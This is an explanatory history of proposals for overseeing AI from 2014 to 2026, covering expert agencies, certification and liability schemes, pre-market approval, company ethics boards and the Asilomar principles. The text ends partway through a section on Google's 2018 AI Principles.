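# What became of the early proposals for AI oversight, 2014 to 2026

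## AI oversight in 2014 and how to judge what survived

AI oversight means checking artificial intelligence systems and, where necessary, restricting them to prevent harm. Governments do some of this through laws, regulators and courts, and companies and professional bodies do some themselves. Between 2014 and 2018 lawyers, researchers, companies and parliaments proposed many new forms of oversight, from expert agencies and certification schemes to bans and world bodies. The nearest equivalents in December 2026 include the European Union's AI Act, government institutes that test advanced AI models, and voluntary testing and outside audits in the United States.

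"Artificial intelligence" had no agreed meaning when the debate began, although any law on the subject needs one. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, pointed out that the field's leading textbook gave eight definitions, some about thinking or acting like a human and others about thinking or acting rationally. The meaning also shifts over time, because people tend to stop regarding a task as a mark of intelligence once computers can perform it.

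### What AI could do in 2014

Image recognition was the field's showpiece. In the annual ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each picture. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) compared that year's winning program with two people who had practised the task. The program's error rate was about 6.8%, against 5.1% for the first person. On a smaller sample, the second person got 12% wrong and the program 5.8%. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error rate of 4.94%, the first published result to beat the 5.1% human figure. That figure came from one person labelling 1,500 photographs, and the new program still failed on pictures that people find easy, especially those that require understanding context.

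Programs had also begun to describe pictures in sentences. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) presented a Google system that wrote captions for photographs. On a standard measure of overlap with captions written by people, it scored 59 on one set of images, compared with 25 for the previous best result and around 69 for people.

Scherer listed programs outside the laboratory that traded shares, reviewed legal documents, searched for suspects' faces and translated newspaper articles into passable English. Driverless cars were further from ordinary use than the publicity suggested. In 2013 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US safety standards for cars, ranked automation from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 4, where the car handles a whole trip alone. The agency added in its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning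 Automated Vehicles* that it knew of no prototype able to use public roads without a person in the driver's seat, ready to take control.

Each of these systems did one kind of job. General models that write, program and analyse images on request did not exist until the 2020s, so most people who drafted rules in these years were thinking of cars, drones, robots and scoring programs.

### Who oversaw it

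No US regulator had charge of AI as such. Each one met it inside the products that it already handled, as Calo (2014), in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, described:

| US regulator | Product | Position in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Driverless cars | Had issued guidance |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Drones | Had orders from Congress to plan their entry into national airspace by 2015 |
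| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Surgical robots | Had approved them and was monitoring their use |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | High-speed trading programs | Had found no solution since the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged within minutes |
| Federal Communications Commission | Radios that choose their own frequency | Was still taking comments after ten years of study |

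Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, called this activity "hopelessly piecemeal". Regulators, states and courts did not share what they learned, and few of them had staff who understood the technology. When Toyota drivers reported that their cars had sped up without warning, NHTSA could not work out whether software was to blame and had to ask NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in 2011. In the same year Nevada passed the first state law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle was so broad that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to repeal it and write another.

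Much of the federal activity was advice. Ratchet+Wrench's *NHTSA Releases Self-Driving Vehicles Guidelines* (2013) quoted the agency's nonbinding recommendation that states should not yet allow self-driving vehicles except for testing.

Courts could act where regulators did not, but almost none had yet ruled on who must pay when an AI system causes harm. Calo expected courts to struggle with such cases, because criminal law and the law of civil wrongs rely on what a person intended or could have foreseen. One of his examples was a program by the artist Darius Kazemi that bought random items on Amazon. If it bought something illegal where Kazemi lived, many statutes would not apply to him, because he had not intended to buy that item.

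Europe came closer to a general rule with Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer made alone. According to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000), the right applied only if there was a decision, it had legal or otherwise significant effects on the person, it rested solely on automated processing, and the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

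The right in Article 15 was weaker than it looks. It did not apply if an employee actively assessed the computer's result before confirming it. Member states could leave it to each person to object, and a successful objection only obliged the organisation to review its criteria, not to change them. A related right, to know the logic of such decisions, may have had more practical effect, because on Bygrave's reading it required organisations to understand and document the steps their software took.

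### Why some people wanted more

Scherer's claim that AI had grown up in a "regulatory vacuum" is too strong for Europe and even for the United States, where the regulators in the table had real powers over cars, aircraft and medical devices. Both lacked laws written for the particular difficulties of AI and people with the knowledge to apply them.

Some of the pressure for oversight came from longer-term fears about AI. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably the biggest threat to human existence, and that "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level" might be wise. Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak, the co-founders of Microsoft and Apple, voiced related concerns within months. Scherer found this striking because leaders of the technology industry usually distrust regulation. Money was also coming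 into the field quickly. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind for $500 million in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics firms it acquired in 2013 and 2014.

American policy, however, favoured leaving AI to the market. Thierer, a researcher at the Mercatus Center in Virginia, traces this approach to the internet policy of the 1990s. Telephone and broadcasting companies had long needed licences and faced price controls. In 1997 the Clinton administration declared that the internet should instead develop as a market, led by the private sector. AI ran on the same computers and networks, so it was treated the same way. Anyone who proposed a new regulator in 2014 was therefore arguing against an established policy that many people credited with the internet's success.

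### The basic tools

Lawyers divide regulation by its timing. *Ex ante* rules apply before harm and set out what a company must do before it builds or sells a product, while *ex post* rules apply after harm and determine who pays or is punished. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) refines this for programs that learn from data by distinguishing the stages before training, between training and release, and after release. It also separates the stage a rule governs from the stage at which someone checks compliance. A rule might limit the data a bank uses to train its credit-scoring program, while inspectors look only after customers complain.

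Licensing is the strongest of the common tools that work in advance. It requires government permission for a developer or a model, and the government can refuse or withdraw that permission. Pre-market approval similarly bars the sale of a product until a public authority has judged it safe. Certification is a finding by an authorised body that a system meets a standard. When certification is optional, uncertified products can still be sold, and a certificate matters only if buyers, insurers or courts give it weight. Under Scherer's own proposal, courts would apply lighter liability to the makers of certified systems.

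Liability applies after harm has occurred. If a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian, under negligence the pedestrian must show that the maker or operator failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the maker or operator pays even if it was careful. Either rule can also change companies' behaviour in advance, because they expect to be sued.

Soft law covers principles, standards and pledges that no court enforces directly, such as NHTSA's advice to the states. Governments can issue it quickly and revise it easily, but a company that ignores it may face only criticism.

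Choosing between these tools partly means choosing who decides. Scherer thought courts were good at finding out what went wrong in a single case, since they can force companies to hand over design records. But courts cannot act until someone sues, and a trial about one injury gives the judge and jury little reason to consider the technology's benefits. An expert agency can look at the whole field and set rules before anyone is hurt. However, its rules may arrive after the product is obsolete, and private companies can outbid it for the few people who understand a new technology.

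### Three institutions that proposals borrowed from

People who wanted AI oversight often described it by pointing to an existing body, usually one of the following.

The FDA decides whether new medicines and the riskiest medical devices may go on sale in the United States. Under a 1938 law, according to an FDA history, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the agency stepped in. After thalidomide, a sleeping pill, caused severe malformations in thousands of babies in Western Europe, Congress changed the law in 1962. Companies then had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to wait for the agency's approval before selling it. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Its *PMA Approvals* describes approval in the top class as "in effect, a private license". A device unlike anything already on the market falls into that class automatically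 unless the agency reclassifies it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can report a violation to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot force a state to comply.

Two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It brings scientists together to assess published climate research, and governments approve the summaries of its reports. The IPCC does not make rules or carry out inspections.

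Calling for an "FDA for AI" is very different from calling for an "IPCC for AI", because the FDA can keep a product off the market, while the IPCC can only tell governments what researchers know.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A problem of timing underlay the choice of tools. The British scholar David Collingridge described it in 1980, and Genus and Stirling quote his account in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's development, when it can still be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are plain, control is "costly and slow", because other machines, businesses and habits have come to depend on the technology and must change with it.

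Scherer thought the harms of AI could be hard to identify early. Further research, and even public use, might be the only way to learn which kinds of AI are harmful, and experts on one generation of systems might be unable to judge the next. This supports delaying rules if early ones are likely to regulate the wrong things, but acting quickly if AI would be too difficult to change later.

Collingridge thought regulators could still act. He advised societies to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and correct. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they use this advice.

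The dilemma is also worse for some technologies than for others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, societies have managed risks better where they understood the cause of harm, or could build precautions into equipment and official routines. They have struggled with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". AI in 2014 seemed to fit that description, since a few people with ordinary computers, in several countries, could write and share the code. But Scherer also noticed that the most significant work was moving into large companies, which a regulator can easily find. How hard AI would be to control depended a good deal on whether that shift continued.

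### How to tell what survived

Few proposals become law exactly as written, so recording only whether each one was adopted would miss most of what happened. It helps to split each proposal into four parts: its function (the problem it should solve), the systems it covers, the power it gives, and the institution that would hold that power. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, similarly lists the actors who could shape AI separately from the levers available to each.

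A proposal is *adopted* if it is in force with the power originally proposed, *transformed* if it is in force with a different power, form or host institution, and *abandoned* if no body that could enact it is still pursuing it. A bill still before a legislature is pending and fits none of these categories. A law with a future start date does not yet count as in force.

Suppose, for example, that in 2015 a teachers' union proposes a National Marking Board. No company could sell schools an essay-marking program until the board had tested it on pupils' work and approved it. The proposal's function is to find unfair marking before it affects anyone's results. It covers essay-marking programs sold to schools, its power is a veto over sales, and its host is a new national board.

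If parliament creates the board and gives it the veto, the proposal is adopted. If the education ministry only publishes a voluntary test for companies, the proposal is transformed, because the function and the systems are the same but the veto is gone. It is also transformed if parliament gives the veto to the existing examinations regulator, although companies would notice little difference from the original plan. Because "transformed" can mean either a large loss of power or a change of institution, the four parts matter more than the label. If the bill fails and no party, minister or regulator takes it up again, the proposal is abandoned, even if the union keeps campaigning for it.

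It is still unclear whether the union deserves any credit. Lawmakers may have taken up its idea (*descent*) or reached something similar by another route (*resemblance*). Descent leaves evidence, which is how Bygrave could trace rules like Article 15 back to a French data protection law of 1978. For the marking board, the best evidence would be an official document that cites the union's paper, or a person who worked on both texts. Distinctive wording shared by the two texts would also be some evidence. That the law came later would be very weak evidence, because a marking scandal could have led ministers to the same answer without the union.

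Many proposals use the FDA, the IAEA or the IPCC as a model, which makes it harder to establish that a later proposal came from an earlier one. Two groups that both copy the FDA will design similar schemes even if neither has heard of the other. Without a citation, a shared author or shared wording, it is safer to conclude only that the proposals are similar.

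## 2014–2017: proposals for an expert agency, certification and pre-market approval

Between 2014 and 2017, five American writers and one British writer proposed new public bodies to oversee AI. Most of them thought existing regulators knew too little about the technology. The powers they proposed for these bodies ranged from giving advice to keeping products off the market.

### Calo's Federal Robotics Commission

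Calo asked for the least power. His Federal Robotics Commission of 2014 would be a small group of engineers working beside experts in law and policy. It would not write rules about robots, at least at first, and it would not punish anyone. Calo gave it six tasks:

- fund basic research in robotics
- attract skilled engineers who might otherwise avoid government work
- advise other federal agencies, for example on driverless cars, drones and high-speed trading
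- advise federal, state and local lawmakers
- bring together companies, officials, academics and campaign groups, from the United States and abroad, to discuss the effects of robots and AI
- file briefs in court cases that turn on complicated interactions between software and hardware.

Calo based his case on mistakes regulators had made with unfamiliar machines. Some critics thought the FDA had approved surgical robots too quickly because it treated them like ordinary keyhole surgery. When a robot malfunctioned, the surgeons had to continue by hand, and the patient spent longer under anaesthetic. The Federal Aviation Administration, whose expertise was in safety, at first tried to avoid the question of drones and privacy. Calo wanted one place in government where people would learn from such cases and pass the lessons on.

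Calo conceded that an existing body could in theory take on this advisory role. He considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had employed a roboticist as an assistant director. But he thought it would be awkward for an institution that advises on one issue, as NIST does on standards, to become a general adviser to agencies, lawmakers and courts. He also thought that if robots became as important as cars or broadcasting, the country would want "the kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate them fully. The Federal Communications Commission had grown in much this way out of a commission that Congress set up in the 1920s to deal with radio. Calo's objection to enforcement therefore applied to 2014 and not necessarily to later years.

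### Altman's five demands

Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, was worried about machines that did not yet exist. In 2015, a few months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, called on all governments to regulate the development of "superhuman machine intelligence". He thought the United States would need a new agency for this, because its government had lost the trust of the technology industry. He wanted regulation to do five things:

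1. Observe progress. Regulators would look around the world for groups that were training such a system or already getting help from one. Companies working towards one would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they did it.
2. Require safeguards during development. Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers cut off from any network, approve each round of a program's self-improvement by hand, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
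3. Require the first superhuman system to follow three operating rules. It must not harm humanity, it must detect other such systems without acting against them, and it must otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Fund research by groups that comply, especially research on safety.
5. Provide a longer-term framework for people to live safely alongside such machines.

A regulator in 2015 could have acted on the first, second and fourth demands, but on little else. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build the operating rules into a machine, and he expected the development safeguards to stop only accidental errors. He did not say where the checkpoint lay or what would happen to a company that ignored it. He relied on investors and large companies being reluctant to break major laws.

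The demand for periodic demonstrations has held up best. It resembles the work of the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023, although most of these cannot compel a company to take part. The resemblance does not show that anyone took the idea from Altman's post, but he gave special thanks for comments on the post to Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. People who went on to run the leading laboratories therefore at least knew of the idea.

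### Scherer's Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer began with the concern that someone injured by an AI system might have nobody to sue for compensation. A system that keeps learning after its sale may do something its designers could not have predicted. His example was C-Path, a program that studied breast cancer samples and found, contrary to medical opinion, that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prospects better than the cancer cells did. Designers want such surprises, but if one injures someone, a court might decide that the system's own experience caused the harm and that holding the designer responsible would be unfair.

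Scherer also thought that an agency with power to ban products would stifle innovation. His Artificial Intelligence Development Act would instead let companies sell AI systems without approval, but make them bear more of the cost if something went wrong. Congress would state the Act's purpose: to ensure that AI is safe, secure, open to human control and aligned with human interests. A new independent agency would do the technical work. Its board would write the rules, and a separate staff of AI specialists would decide which systems to certify.

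A developer who wanted a certificate would first test the system in a closed environment. The board's rules might forbid testers to connect the system to a network, or to a robot or 3-D printer through which it could act on the physical world. They might also forbid tests on systems above a certain level of computing power. Strict liability would not apply to tests that followed the rules, because the agency would need the results to make good decisions.

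The developer would then apply and hand over the complete source code, a description of every hardware and software environment used in testing, the test results, and anything else relevant to safety. Agency staff would run their own tests and compare the system with published standards. Scherer suggested that the standards could cover the risk of physical harm, the alignment of the system's goals, and how people could keep control of it. The agency could certify a system for some settings only, or only in combination with certain safety procedures. It would have a faster procedure for new versions, and another for a system moving from one certified use to a second, such as from cars to aircraft.

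If the system was certified, an accident victim would have to prove negligence in its design, manufacture or operation. If the victim won but all the companies involved were insolvent, the victim could claim the shortfall from a fund run by the agency. The agency would also have to publish a report whenever someone won a negligence case over a certified design, much as US investigators do after an air crash.

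Liability for an uncertified system would be strict and also "joint and several", meaning that the victim could recover the whole loss from any one company that helped develop, distribute, sell or operate it. That company would then have to sue the others for their shares. A shop that sold an uncertified robot could have to pay for a programmer's mistake, so shops would have good reason to ask about certificates before stocking a product.

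Software is easy to alter, so Scherer expected many disputes over whether the system that caused the harm was still the one the agency had certified. A judge would settle this before trial. If the system had changed, the judge would determine when it departed from the certified version. Companies responsible for it before then would keep their protection, and later ones would face strict liability. A maker could also lose its protection by selling to a distributor without a contract that forbade modifications.

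Scherer's proposed Act would presumptively exempt programs already in commercial operation a year before it passed, although the agency could set up a separate review for any that seemed dangerous.

### What a certificate would be worth

An invented example shows how strong the incentive might be. Suppose a company sells a warehouse robot that has a 5% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm. Without a certificate, the company's expected liability is $500,000 a year. With a certificate, it pays only if the victim can prove negligence. If the chance of that is 40%, expected liability falls to $200,000 a year. The company should be willing to spend up to $300,000 a year on getting and keeping the certificate, including the cost of tests, delay and showing its source code to officials.

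This calculation assumes that the certificate does not change the chance of an accident, that victims always sue, and that they always win against an uncertified system. It also assumes that the company can pay, recovers nothing from other companies, pays no legal fees, and cares only about its average costs.

The value of the certificate depends heavily on how easily a victim could prove negligence:

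| Chance of proving negligence | Yearly liability without a certificate | Yearly liability with a certificate | Most the certificate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 |
| 40% | $500,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| 90% | $500,000 | $450,000 | $50,000 |

A careful company therefore gains more than a careless one, as Scherer would have wanted. But a company also gains if negligence is hard to prove because nobody can work out what the software did. EU lawmakers later took up this problem in their liability proposals.

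The incentive is also weaker for companies with little money. If the robot's maker has only $2 million, it cannot pay more than that, however large the harm. Its expected liability is $100,000 a year without a certificate and $40,000 with one, so the certificate is worth at most $60,000 a year. Joint and several liability helps only if there is a richer distributor or operator from whom the victim can collect.

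The $300,000 that the company saves in the main example would otherwise have gone to victims. Scherer's fund would not replace it, because the fund would pay only people who had already proved negligence. The scheme must therefore be justified by the accidents that testing prevents. If testing halved the risk, expected harm would fall from $500,000 to $250,000 a year. Fewer people would be hurt, but victims would bear $150,000 of that harm themselves, whereas under strict liability they would bear nothing.

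Liability works worst for the largest harms, because no company could pay for them. Scherer accepted that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, an approval system like the FDA's might be necessary. He also mentioned several milder alternatives, including compulsory insurance and a law requiring companies to publish their code.

### Tutt's "FDA for Algorithms"

Andrew Tutt, a US Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, wanted a regulator to have the veto that Scherer had left out. His 2017 paper, *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed that companies should need a federal agency's approval before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. To get it, they would have to show that an algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that they had taken satisfactory steps to prevent harmful misuse.

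Tutt chose the FDA because he thought machine-learning programs resemble drugs. Chemists often cannot predict what a drug will do in the body. Pfizer was developing Viagra for heart disease when it discovered that the drug treats erectile dysfunction. Programs that learn from data can be just as hard to predict or explain. When IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, it answered "Toronto" to a question in the category "U.S. Cities", and its engineers could only suggest possible reasons.

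Tutt proposed giving the agency three powers, the mildest of which was to set standards. The agency would sort algorithms by how predictable, explainable and generally intelligent they were, and leave the great majority alone. For the rest, it could publish performance and design standards, and guidance on how to divide liability among programmers, distributors and users.

The agency could also require disclosure. Under the lightest requirement, an outside organisation would certify parts of the code or training data while keeping them secret. A company might instead have to describe in general terms how well its algorithm worked and which errors it was most likely to make, or, in some cases, reveal technical details that state law protected as trade secrets.

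Tutt reserved the strongest power, pre-market approval, for certain algorithms in certain uses. The agency would work with the company to design studies of the product's safety. It could then attach conditions to its approval, such as limiting a self-driving program to highways. Anyone who marketed an unapproved algorithm, or used an approved one for an unapproved purpose, could face legal penalties.

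One of Tutt's sample standards would require a self-driving car to show, with 95% statistical confidence, that it was involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure he based on US roads in 2012. If fatal accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the car would have to drive about 265 million miles without one to meet this standard. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take around 12 years to cover that distance. The maker would presumably have rewritten the software many times by then, so a regulator applying this standard would need to accept simulations or other indirect evidence.

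His standard for programs that screen job applicants would be much easier to check. It came from an existing federal guideline, under which the selection rate for any racial, ethnic or gender group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If a program passed 50% of men, it would have to pass at least 40% of women. A company could calculate this from a few thousand past applications.

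Tutt preferred one agency to several because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly a drone, and two regulators might treat it differently. He also borrowed an argument that Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren had made for a new consumer finance agency. They found that the regulators with power over banks had little interest in protecting customers, and that the regulator interested in doing so lacked the necessary power. Tutt expected safety regulators to neglect algorithms similarly, because each would have authority over only a small share of them.

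Tutt's main answer to people who thought a new agency unnecessary was the history of the FDA. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, and the next year Congress gave the FDA power to review new drugs. Thalidomide led to stricter rules in 1962. Tutt urged Congress to act before an algorithm caused a comparable disaster. But this history suggests that his proposal had poor prospects, since Congress acted both times only after a disaster.

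### Shneiderman's safety board and Mulgan's commission

In November 2016 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, called in the journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* for independent oversight of algorithms, and he proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, a lecture in London, Shneiderman (2017) described three kinds of oversight: reviewing plans before a system is built, monitoring it continuously while it is in use, and analysing failures afterwards. His example of monitoring was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. His model for analysing failures was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

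Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars* described a case such a board might have taken up. Researchers had trained a skin-cancer detection program mainly on pictures of white skin, so it might miss cancer in people with darker skin. Under Shneiderman's scheme, reviewers could have asked about the pictures before the program reached a clinic. Monitors could then have compared its errors across patients, and investigators could have studied any cancers it missed.

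Shneiderman recognised that much would depend on whether the board was independent, could subpoena evidence and could enforce its recommendations. He also opposed "hold harmless" contracts, in which a customer agrees not to blame the supplier for damage. In March 2023 Maryland Today reported that he was again calling for national action, this time citing the crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners.

The British proposal gave more weight to public trust. Geoff Mulgan, who ran Nesta, a foundation that supports innovation, first presented it in a talk to the Alan Turing Institute in February 2016. *A machine intelligence commission for the UK* argued that the public would accept new uses of data and algorithms only if an institution could "interrogate, inspect and influence" their development. Mulgan thought Britain had earned such trust for human fertilisation, where new techniques had become established,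 but not for genetically modified crops or the sharing of health records. He also thought a regulator could help an industry grow.

Members of Parliament soon asked for something similar but weaker, a body that would not need the right to inspect a company's software. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence*. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, a trade magazine, the committee wanted a commission at the Alan Turing Institute to examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI.

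Nesta later stated that the government was putting Mulgan's idea into practice as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. This is some evidence that the centre grew out of his proposal, although Mulgan ran Nesta, and the MPs' recommendation may have mattered as much. The government transformed the proposal by creating an advisory body that kept the function of building trust but lacked the power to inspect.

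### Objections and replies

Critics worried first about capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Calo acknowledged the risk but treated it as part of an old debate about agencies that had little to do with robots. This was a weak reply, because an agency that has to learn about a new technology from the companies that make it is unusually vulnerable to capture. Tutt gave a better reply, arguing that an agency sharing responsibility with an existing regulator would be harder to capture because the industry would have to win over both. He accepted that concentrating authority was risky but thought the alternative was incoherence and inaction. Scherer observed that wealthy companies also have more influence in legislatures and courts, so leaving AI to those institutions would not remove the problem.

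*Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, raised a related objection, predicting that Calo's commissioners would seek larger budgets and more power and would end up doing to robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear energy. Calo had already said that an advisory commission might be the start of a real regulator, but unlike the magazine, he did not think that would be a bad thing.

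Others doubted the need for a new body. Frank Tobe, who published the trade site The Robot Report, complained in Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) that Calo had overlooked the National Robotics Initiative, two groups in Congress and other federal efforts that were already making slow progress. Calo's preference for starting afresh did not fully answer this objection, because he had not shown that coordinating the existing efforts would cost at least as much as creating a new body.

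The objection that rules would be premature had more effect on the designs. Calo largely agreed with it, so the commission he proposed would only advise. He added that regulation can help a new industry, and noted that Google had lobbied Nevada for a law on driverless cars. Altman thought American companies were far enough ahead to keep their lead under "a little bit of regulation". Tutt argued that algorithms were improving so fast that regulation might go from "too soon" to "too late" almost at once.

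Scherer's design comes closest to avoiding the Collingridge dilemma. If his agency set a bad standard, a company could ignore it and keep selling, though stricter liability would cost it money, and the agency could correct the standard later. However, Scherer warned that some companies leave an industry when courts impose strict liability. For a small company that could not get insurance, his optional certificate might work much like a licence.

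The hardest objection concerned definitions. Tobe pointed out that nobody can regulate what they have not defined, and roboticists had not agreed on what a robot was. The novelist Cory Doctorow doubted that any legal principle could apply to robots without being equally useful for computers. Calo replied that robots act on the physical world, and that US law already treats physical harm differently. If a word processor destroys an important document, the owner usually cannot sue the software company, because the loss is only economic. That protection does not apply if a program injures someone.

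Scherer could not use this answer, because his Act covered software as well as robots. He considered defining AI as machines that pursue goals, but a simple stamping machine could be said to have a goal. A definition based on acting rationally would include harmless chess programs and exclude dangerous ones that behave irrationally. He left the choice to the agency, which would review the definition periodically and submit it to Congress for approval. This makes sense for a changing field, but the definition would also decide which companies faced strict liability. Every company near the boundary would have reason to lobby over it, at the agency and in Congress.

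Tutt suggested a scale instead of a single definition. It ran from programs that follow fixed instructions, through programs that people struggle to predict or explain, to machines that match human intelligence or improve themselves. Predictability is closer to what makes a system dangerous than any general definition of AI, but Tutt left the agency to work out how to measure it. The top of his scale still depended on deciding what counts as intelligence.

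### What the White House concluded in October 2016

The Obama administration decided against a general AI regulator. The National Science and Technology Council set out this position in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), after five public workshops and a request for comments that drew 161 responses. According to *Smart Regulations* (2016), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, most respondents considered existing regulation sufficient, with adaptations only where necessary.

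The National Science and Technology Council similarly said that when an AI product poses a risk that an existing regulator already handles, officials should first ask whether the current rules are adequate, and then whether they need to be adapted for AI. It said officials should consider the risks that AI reduces as well as those it adds. If a new rule would raise costs or delay useful inventions, they should look for ways to ease the burden without making people less safe.

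The council's main examples were driverless cars and drones. The Department of Transportation was hiring experts, setting up places for experiments, and planning to allow more uses as evidence of safe operation built up. The hiring addressed part of Calo's complaint, since the department would no longer have to borrow engineers from NASA. But each department would still learn separately, an arrangement he had called piecemeal.

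For AI in general, the council relied on the people who build it. *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a notice from the Washington privacy group EPIC, quoted the council's conclusion that practitioners must ensure that AI systems are "governable", transparent and understandable. Scherer and Tutt wanted many of the same qualities but would have had officials test for them.

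The council also thought it "very unlikely" that machines would match general human intelligence within 20 years. It recommended that the government monitor progress around the world in case developments elsewhere required a change in US policy. Altman had also thought superhuman machines were probably decades away, but unlike the council, he wanted companies to show regulators their systems and accept safeguards well in advance.

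By December 2026, Congress had created none of the four bodies that Calo, Scherer, Tutt and Shneiderman proposed, although some members took up the idea of a licensing agency in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

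## 2014–2026: ethics boards, principles and company pledges

In October 2016 the White House left the job of keeping AI governable largely to the people who build it, some of whom had already offered to do it. From 2014, companies and researchers set up ethics boards, signed lists of principles and promised to stop work in certain circumstances. Nearly all of these measures were soft law, meaning they were not legally binding.

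### Company ethics boards

When DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in January 2014, they reportedly made Google agree to an ethics board that would oversee the use of their technology. Neither company named the members or published any decisions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board ever changed a company decision. In 2019 *1843*, a magazine from The Economist, reported a further agreement that would give such a board control over any artificial general intelligence (AGI) DeepMind created. AGI usually means a system that can match people at most mental work. DeepMind also spent years asking for a more independent legal structure. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal, and merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

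In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, which later brought in campaign groups and universities. It publishes research and guidance, for example on AI-generated media, but it cannot inspect or punish its members. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

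On 26 March 2019, Google announced an outside board, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, to advise it on subjects such as facial recognition. The council's eight members were to meet four times that year, and Google was free to ignore their advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met.

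The company board with the clearest powers in 2026 is OpenAI's safety committee, which state officials do much to protect. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could demand conditions when it reorganised in 2025. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) confirms that the committee, which is part of the nonprofit's board, can halt the release of a model even if it passes the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the new for-profit company, and OpenAI must warn the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

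The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's structure, reported this testimony but doubted that the committee could do its job, because its members are part-time, it has no publicly known dedicated staff, and all the nonprofit's other directors also sat on the company's board. The arrangement resembles DeepMind's, but nothing suggests that OpenAI copied it.

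### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, invited researchers and company leaders to Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on limits for genetic engineering. FLI wanted to find out whether people in the field shared a vision for AI.

FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the organisers reached their list of principles. They gathered opinions from published reports, merged those that overlapped, and surveyed the participants before the meeting. At Asilomar, small groups rewrote the draft and sometimes produced competing versions of one principle. A final survey measured support for every version, and FLI kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants. They covered research, ethics and longer-term risks. One was that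 developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another was that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.

A 90% approval threshold favours wording that people can accept for opposite reasons. One principle advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but was bothered that it seemed to hint that superhuman AI was close, a concern he thought distracted from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to prepare for AI that would become as capable as possible. Both men signed, although they would probably have funded very different safety work.

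California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018 in a resolution that imposed no duties. FLI continues to use them, but its leaders no longer expect companies to govern themselves. In February 2026 its co-founder Max Tegmark argued that people should not have to rely on companies' own rules to protect them and called on lawmakers to act.

### Google's AI Principles

Google's promises of June 2018 were more specific, because its employees had pressured the company. Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of staff signed a letter of protest, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI Principles.

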